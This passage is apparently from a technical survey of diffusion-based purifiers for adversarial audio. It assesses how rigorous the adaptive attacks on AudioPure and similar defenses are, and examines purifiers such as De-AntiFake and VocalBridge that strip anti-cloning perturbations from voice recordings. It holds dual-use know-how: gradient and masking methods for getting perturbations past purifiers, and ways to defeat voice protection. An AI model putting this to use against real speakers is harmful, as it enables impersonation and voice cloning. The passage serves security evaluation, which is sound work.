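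They left WavePurifier out of the adaptive test because it runs the diffusion model three times per recording, and they expect it to behave like DiffPure. Guo and colleagues, who developed WavePurifier, assume that an attacker makes each adversarial example with limited computation, because an attack that needed more would be impractical. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to attack thousands of smart speakers, but less so for someone who needs a single recording to impersonate a customer or pass off a fake. Schwarzer and colleagues already used about an hour of computing time for each of their attacks on speech enhancement.

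### How thorough the tests were

The table compares the attacks. The most thorough tests on images used exact gradients, averaged them over 20 to 128 random runs per step, and in some cases scored ten or more purifications of each image.

| Test | Gradient through the purifier | Random runs per step | Attack steps | Recordings | Purifications scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, AudioPure | Adjoint | Several settings tried | 10 to 150 | Probably about 100 | Not stated |
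| *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, AudioPure | Not stated | Not stated | 10 to 100 | 100 | Five runs of the experiment |
| Bai and colleagues, AudioPure and PnP | Not stated | Not stated; momentum combines steps | 50 | 4,000 trials | Not stated |
| Kayhan and Yan, DGAP | BPDA | 8 | 20 | 120 fake, 120 genuine | Not stated |

Each test has a different weakness. Wu and colleagues ran enough steps but used a doubtful gradient. Kayhan and Yan used EOT, but with few steps and the identity as a stand-in. Bai and colleagues have by far the largest sample, but their attack hadn't leveled off even on the bare verifier. Because of these weaknesses, and because the tests used different tasks and budgets (from about 0.0009 to 0.005 per sample), we can't tell from the published error rates which purifier is best.

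A better test of AudioPure would backpropagate directly through its three reverse steps, average at least 20 runs per attack step, and continue until accuracy stopped falling under both L2 and L∞ budgets. This attack would need far fewer network evaluations on AudioPure than in the image retests, where every run took 100 reverse steps.

### One purification or ten

If AudioPure's 84% came from one purification per recording, the system made a mistake in 16% of purifications. As with DiffPure, an attacker who can resubmit the same recording may succeed much more often.

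Suppose that recording i has a probability pᵢ of failing on each try. The share of recordings that fail at least once in ten independent tries is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰.

The answer depends on how the failures are spread. The table gives three possibilities, each with an average failure rate of 16%. The last column assumes that the system purifies each recording ten times and makes a mistake if at least six of the results are wrong.

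| How failures are spread | Fail at least once in ten tries | Fail a majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of recordings always fail, the rest never do | 16% | 16% |
| Half of recordings fail 32% of the time, the rest never do | 49% | 3% |
| Every recording fails 16% of the time | 83% | 0.2% |

The same 84% could therefore mean that a persistent attacker gets anywhere from 16% to 83% of recordings through, the full range possible for an average failure rate of 16%. Because the formula rises steeply at first and then levels off, a persistent attacker benefits most when failures are spread evenly across recordings. An even spread also helps a defender who takes a vote, at least until the attacker designs perturbations to defeat it.

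On images, a classifier using DiffPure labeled nearly half of the attacked images correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. An evaluator could measure how often this happens with AudioPure by purifying each of 100 finished adversarial recordings ten times. At the 1.02 seconds per recording that Wu and colleagues measured, this would take 17 minutes.

Ten tries may be the wrong limit for some systems, since a bank might block callers after three failed attempts and a website might accept unlimited uploads.

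### Which image results carry over

The noise hides a perturbation about equally well in AudioPure and in DiffPure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. When a diffusion model scales them to the range from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.0627, and DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.34 relative to the original image. The length of the largest perturbation, measured in standard deviations of the noise along any one direction, is

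DiffPure: √3072 × 0.0627 / 0.34 ≈ 10.2

AudioPure at step 3: √16000 × 0.002 / 0.0245 ≈ 10.3.

The amount of noise doesn't explain why AudioPure has 84% robust accuracy and DiffPure has about 46%. The networks and tasks differ, and ten spoken digits may be easier to tell apart than ten kinds of photographed objects.

*ADBM* found that, with exact gradients, DiffPure was about as robust with one reverse step as with 100, so AudioPure's short reverse process is no reason to expect more robustness. The numerical errors that build up over 100 steps matter less for AudioPure, but they apply in full to DGAP, whose strong purification runs for up to 300 steps.

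Longer recordings allow the attacker a larger perturbation relative to the noise. Under a fixed L∞ budget, the perturbation's maximum L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of samples, while the noise along any one direction stays the same. For a ten-second recording at AudioPure's default setting, the ratio of the two rises from 10 to about 33. But a speaker verifier combines evidence from the whole recording, so the attacker may need to change all of it.

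*De-AntiFake* cuts speech into pieces of 16,000 samples, the input length of its DiffWave model, and purifies each piece separately. An attacker can also compute the gradient in pieces. The attacker first computes the protected model's gradient with respect to the whole purified recording, then backpropagates it through the purifier one piece at a time. As recordings get longer, memory use for the purifier stays constant and computation time grows in proportion to length.

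Transcription differs more from image classification, because the attacker may need many words to come out right. Suppose that a perturbation produces the attacker's words in each one-second piece 80% of the time, with independent noise in each piece. A five-second command then succeeds with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript needs just one piece to go wrong. If each piece goes wrong 20% of the time, the chance of at least one error in five seconds is 67%. Random purification should therefore protect better against planted commands than against disruption. Speaker verifiers and deepfake detectors return one score per recording, so they are more like image classifiers.

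The most damaging attack on image purifiers used smooth, low-frequency changes that exceeded the usual pixel limit but were still hard to see. The closest audio equivalent is probably a perturbation hidden by auditory masking, which can be much stronger where the speech is loud. AudioPure adds white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies up to 8 kHz, while speech has most of its energy in a few bands.

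A rough calculation shows how an attacker could use masking to hide a perturbation stronger than the purifier's noise. At step 3, the noise is 12 dB below speech with an amplitude of 0.1. A band 100 Hz wide contains one eightieth of the noise power, which is 19 dB less, so the noise in that band is 31 dB below the speech as a whole. If the band holds a tenth of the speech energy, and listeners don't notice a perturbation 15 dB below the speech in the same band, the perturbation can be 25 dB below the speech as a whole. This is 6 dB stronger than the purifier's noise in that band. Raising the noise enough to cover the perturbation would damage the quieter consonants first. None of the adaptive tests in the table used masking.

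Retraining the purifier has so far helped more for images than for audio. *ADBM* gained about five points against L∞ attacks by training on perturbations computed through the purifier. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned AudioPure on perturbations designed to change the mel spectrogram as much as possible, and its accuracy under a 70-step attack fell from 84% to 82%. They computed those perturbations without regard to the purifier or the classifier, so the training data included no examples of adaptive attacks.

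## Purification used against voice-cloning protection

A voice-cloning model needs only a few seconds of someone's speech to produce new speech in that voice, either from text or from a recording of another speaker, depending on the model. To prevent cloning, a speaker (the protector) can add a faint perturbation to their recordings before publishing them. Listeners still hear the right voice, but the model extracts the wrong one, and the clone sounds like someone else. The perturbed recording is technically an ordinary adversarial example, except that the perturbation is now the defense. Anyone who wants to copy the voice (the cloner) can use a purifier against this defense by purifying the recording before cloning it.

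### Why the order of moves matters

Someone protecting a voice recording must choose the perturbation before publishing it, and a cloner can choose a purifier afterwards, possibly years later. The order is reversed when a purifier defends a recognizer, because the defender installs the purifier first and the attacker then looks for a perturbation that gets through.

Let A(δ, p) be the share of clones that a speaker verifier accepts as genuine when the protector adds δ and the cloner uses purifier p. The protector wants A to be low, and the cloner wants it to be high. When each side plays as well as possible, the outcomes are

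protector moves first: min over δ of [max over p of A(δ, p)]

cloner moves first: max over p of [min over δ of A(δ, p)].

The second value is never higher than the first, so moving second never hurts. Suppose that perturbation 1 holds acceptance to 10% against purifier 1 but allows 80% against purifier 2, and that perturbation 2 does the reverse. A protector who knows the purifier can hold acceptance to 10%, but one who has to commit first faces 80%, because the attacker can then choose the purifier that works better against that perturbation.

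The cloner can also run a random purifier many times on the same recording, and needs only one convincing clone. This is the same as worst-of-N evaluation, except that the attacker is now the one purifying the audio and the defender is the one who added the perturbation.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made the order-of-moves argument about photographs that people perturb to confuse face recognition. The perturbation is fixed once someone has collected the picture, but it has to fool every future model, so a company can wait for a better model. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested perturbations that artists add to their work to prevent imitation of their style. They found that simple existing techniques such as image upscaling could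 bypass all the protections they tested.

### De-AntiFake

*De-AntiFake* was the first paper to test systematically whether voice protection survives purification. It assumes that the cloner doesn't know which protection the speaker used. In its tests, existing purifiers removed much of the perturbation but also blurred the details that distinguish one voice from another. The words remained, which is enough for speech recognition, but a cloning model also needs those details.

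De-AntiFake therefore introduces a two-stage purifier, which later papers call by the same name. The first stage is a DiffWave purifier like AudioPure, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The second is another diffusion model that restores lost detail, guided by the average spectrum of each speech sound in the transcript. After the first stage, clean and protected recordings affect a cloning model similarly, so the team could train the second stage on clean speech alone, by pairing each original with its purified version.

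The evaluation covered three protections on 25 LibriSpeech speakers. AttackVC changes the voice representation that one cloning model extracts, AntiFake targets four voice-representation extractors at once, and VoiceGuard uses auditory masking to hide its perturbation. The six cloning models were YourTTS, SV2TTS, Tortoise, DiffVC, OpenVoice and SeedVC. AttackVC and VoiceGuard could not protect against SeedVC, so their averages cover only the other five models.

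The main measure is the share of clones that a speaker verifier accepts as the real speaker. The team kept only clones that had passed at least one of two verifiers when made from clean speech. The table gives results for one verifier, which uses a voice representation called a d-vector. SpeakerGuard is the better of two sets of simple audio transformations.

| Purifier | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
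|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| SpeakerGuard | 14.6% | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| DualPure | 1.1% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| WavePurifier | 29.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| AudioPure | 45.1% | 77.7% | 71.2% |
| De-AntiFake | 76.2% | 86.1% | 83.0% |

AudioPure, which was built for spoken digits, already defeats most of the protection from AttackVC and VoiceGuard. The second stage adds 8 to 12 points against those two and 31 points against AntiFake, but on its own it averaged only 37%. Voices in AntiFake recordings were harder to clone with DualPure than with no purifier. DualPure rebuilds the sound from 32 frequency bands, which is enough detail to recognize a command but too little to reproduce a voice.

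De-AntiFake takes 1.4 seconds to purify each second of audio on an RTX A6000, about nine times as long as AudioPure. That would be a drawback for live speech recognition, but someone cloning a voice can purify a few short recordings offline.

### VocalBridge

*VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) moved purification into the compressed representation of EnCodec, a neural audio codec. It adapted the adversarial diffusion bridge that image researchers had used to strengthen DiffPure, so the network learns to remove the added noise and the perturbation together. Unlike De-AntiFake, it trains on pairs of clean and protected recordings from speakers other than the target. A second version, VocalBridge-W, uses the Whisper recognizer to estimate the timing of speech sounds, so it doesn't need a transcript.

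The evaluation covered five protections, six cloning models and three speaker verifiers on 4,526 recordings. The restoration rate is the share of clones rejected without purification that the verifier accepts when the cloner purifies the protected recording first. The table gives averages over all cloning models and verifiers.

| Protection | AudioPure | DualPure | De-AntiFake | VocalBridge-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
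| AntiFake | 12.2% | 9.0% | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Attack-VC | 34.0% | 37.4% | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| GAN-ADV | 11.1% | 11.5% | 14.7% | 32.8% |
| POP | 8.3% | 10.6% | 21.6% | 35.6% |
| SafeSpeech | 14.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% | 28.9% |

VocalBridge-W performs best against every protection except AntiFake, though its lead on SafeSpeech is negligible. *SafeSpeech* (2025) reported robustness to both traditional and advanced methods of removing perturbations. Less than a year later, two purifiers each restored more than a quarter of the clones that SafeSpeech had blocked.

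These rates aren't directly comparable with De-AntiFake's much higher ones, because the restoration rate leaves out clones that passed verification without purification and includes cases where the cloning model would have failed even on clean speech. The rate also depends heavily on the verifier. For AntiFake recordings cloned with StyleTTS2, the basic VocalBridge had a restoration rate of 58% with one verifier, 22% with another and 3% with the third.

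The ranking of purifiers differs between the two studies. Against AttackVC, De-AntiFake was the best purifier and DualPure the worst in the De-AntiFake paper, but in the *VocalBridge* tests DualPure restored more than twice as many clones as De-AntiFake. The studies used different cloning models, verifiers and recordings, so neither table establishes a general ranking.

To test purification when a cloner has no examples of the protection in use, Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained a version of their purifier on GAN-ADV alone and tried it on the other four protections. The average restoration rate hardly changed for Attack-VC and POP, but it fell from 26% to 18% for AntiFake and from 28% to 22% for SafeSpeech. They describe the two versions as closely aligned, which is accurate only for Attack-VC and POP.

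### A protector who knows the purifier

*De-AntiFake* also tested adaptive protection, in which the protector has full access to the purifier and its gradients. The protector ran AttackVC for 150 steps against the DiffVC cloning model, using either BPDA gradients through both purification stages or adjoint gradients through only the first, without the restoration stage. It averaged each gradient over 1, 5, 10 or 15 random runs (EOT).

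Even when protectors adapted using 15 runs, the verifier accepted more than 80% of the clones made from purified recordings, compared with 93.5% without adaptation for the same protection and cloning model. The team concluded that protectors would find it hard to adapt even with full access.

Poor gradients would give the same result. BPDA had already made DiffPure and a vocoder look far more robust than they were under exact gradients. De-AntiFake's second stage regenerates much of the spectrogram, so treating it as the identity in the backward pass is probably inaccurate too. The adjoint method can be inaccurate even over a few steps, and here it also optimized the perturbation against a one-stage purifier, although the test used a two-stage one. The number of random runs averaged made little difference, but that doesn't rule out poor gradients, because averaging can't correct an error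 that all the runs share.

The test therefore shows only that two weak forms of adaptation fail against one cloning model, and stronger adaptation might still work. According to the paper's appendix, stronger attacks have beaten diffusion purifiers on images. Applying such attacks to long recordings takes a lot of memory, so the appendix suggests processing the recordings in pieces or using a shortened purifier to compute the gradient.

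Checkpointing would also solve the memory problem, but it would take longer. If a checkpointed gradient takes as long as four runs of the purifier, each gradient for a five-second recording would take 28 seconds, and 150 steps with 15 runs each would take almost 18 hours on one graphics card. That is impractical for someone who posts every day, but possible for a researcher testing whether adaptation works.

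Abbasihafshejani and colleagues repeated the BPDA test on VocalBridge-W, using StyleTTS2 and only the verifier with the highest error rate of their three. They argue that BPDA is necessary because the codec rounds its values and the diffusion model is random, but only the rounding blocks the gradient. A protector could replace just the rounding step with the identity when computing gradients and differentiate through the diffusion model, using EOT to handle the randomness.

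Their results also don't rule out that adaptation worked. They report that the restoration rate stayed above 20% with adaptation, but without it the rate was between 45% and 64% for the same cloning model and verifier, depending on the protection. If the adaptive rate was close to 20%, even this crude gradient cut the purifier's success by more than half. They also report that the verifier accepted more than 75% of all clones, but this includes clones the protection had never stopped.

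Research on images suggests that a protector might not need to know the exact purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list BPDA with EOT as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. They instead computed perturbations through a diffusion purifier shortened to three steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers, including filters, JPEG compression and DiffPure. With a budget of 4/255, the perturbations fooled the classifier 80.4% of the time on average. If this held for speech, a perturbation designed to survive one public purifier might survive others, which would reduce the cloner's advantage of choosing a purifier after the protection is applied. However, the tests all used the same classifier, and a voice protector usually doesn't know the cloning model either.

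The weakness of these adaptive tests matters little to a speaker deciding whether to rely on protection, because a real protector rarely knows the purifier in advance, and a cloner whose purifier failed could switch to another. It matters much more to someone who wants to put a purifier in front of a verifier, because the attacker can then design the attack after the purifier is in place. The non-adaptive results, across six protections in the two studies, are further evidence that diffusion purifiers can disrupt perturbations fixed in advance while keeping enough of the voice to clone. The adaptive results provide little evidence about how purifiers would perform against an attacker who computes accurate gradients through them.

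### Protections designed to survive purification

Ordinary denoising is often not enough to undo voice protection. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao et al., 2026) tested 18 cloning models on recordings that were protected with SPEC, a variant of SafeSpeech, and then cleaned with the DEMUCS speech-enhancement network. For most models, the clones still resembled the speaker less and sounded worse than clones made from unprotected speech.

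Some protections are now designed to make the perturbation harder to separate from speech. RoVo (2025) changes a learned representation of the recording instead of its waveform, on the theory that enhancement networks haven't learned to remove the resulting distortions. VocalBridge also works on a learned representation, but its evaluation did not include RoVo.

In *MUTE*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to block talking-head models, which animate a portrait to match a recording. They concentrate the perturbation where the speech is loud, because denoisers tend to remove faint sounds. The table shows a score for how well the lips match the speech, so a low score means the protection worked. The last column shows how much of the drop in score caused by the protection each purifier reversed, as a share of that drop.

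| Recording | Lip-sync score | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 5.66 | n/a |
| Protected | 1.33 | 0% |
| Protected, then DEMUCS | 1.53 | 5% |
| Protected, then WavePurifier | 3.49 | 50% |
| Protected, then purifier designed against MUTE | 4.27 | 68% |

MUTE did better than the six other perturbation methods in all of these tests. But the last purifier recovered two thirds of the loss just by smoothing the band of frequencies that MUTE uses, with the smoothing optimized for each recording. Kim and colleagues also offer an optional addition that disguises the speaker's identity from text-to-speech cloning, which they tested on protected recordings without a purifier.

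*Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) reports that a verifier still rejected more than 90% of clones after purification with four simple operations: coarser rounding, resampling, filtering, and rebuilding the waveform from a mel spectrogram. Similar operations achieved little even against the older protections in the *De-AntiFake* tests, so surviving them is weak evidence of robustness.

A learned purifier did succeed in a related test from the same month. Anonymization software disguises a speaker's voice, and *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) adds a perturbation to make the speaker harder to identify. Most purifiers weakened the perturbation but also distorted the speech, which made identification harder. Only DAP, the diffusion purifier for speaker verification, removed almost all the protection, at perturbation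 budgets up to 0.3 on the paper's scale. The protection was still of some use, because attackers had to train and run a diffusion model to defeat it.

A protector can also attack the purifier. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) does this for images, with perturbations that make the purifier distort the picture. An image generator trained on the distorted pictures then learns the wrong subject, even though its training works normally. Perturbations can similarly make speech-enhancement networks output gibberish. But a cloner would probably notice a ruined recording and try a different purifier.

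Protectors are in a better position when they don't have to fix the perturbation in advance. *TTS-Guard* (2026) addresses a different problem, detecting whether a commercial service is running a copy of someone's text-to-speech model. The model's owner sends the service perturbed recordings and looks for a fingerprint in the clones it returns. With De-AntiFake as the purifier, AntiFake's protection rate fell from 97% to 41%, while TTS-Guard still worked 83% of the time. The owner can send new recordings whenever the service changes. Purifying the input also damages the service's own product, and in this test it lowered the rated quality of the cloned speech by 0.42 points.
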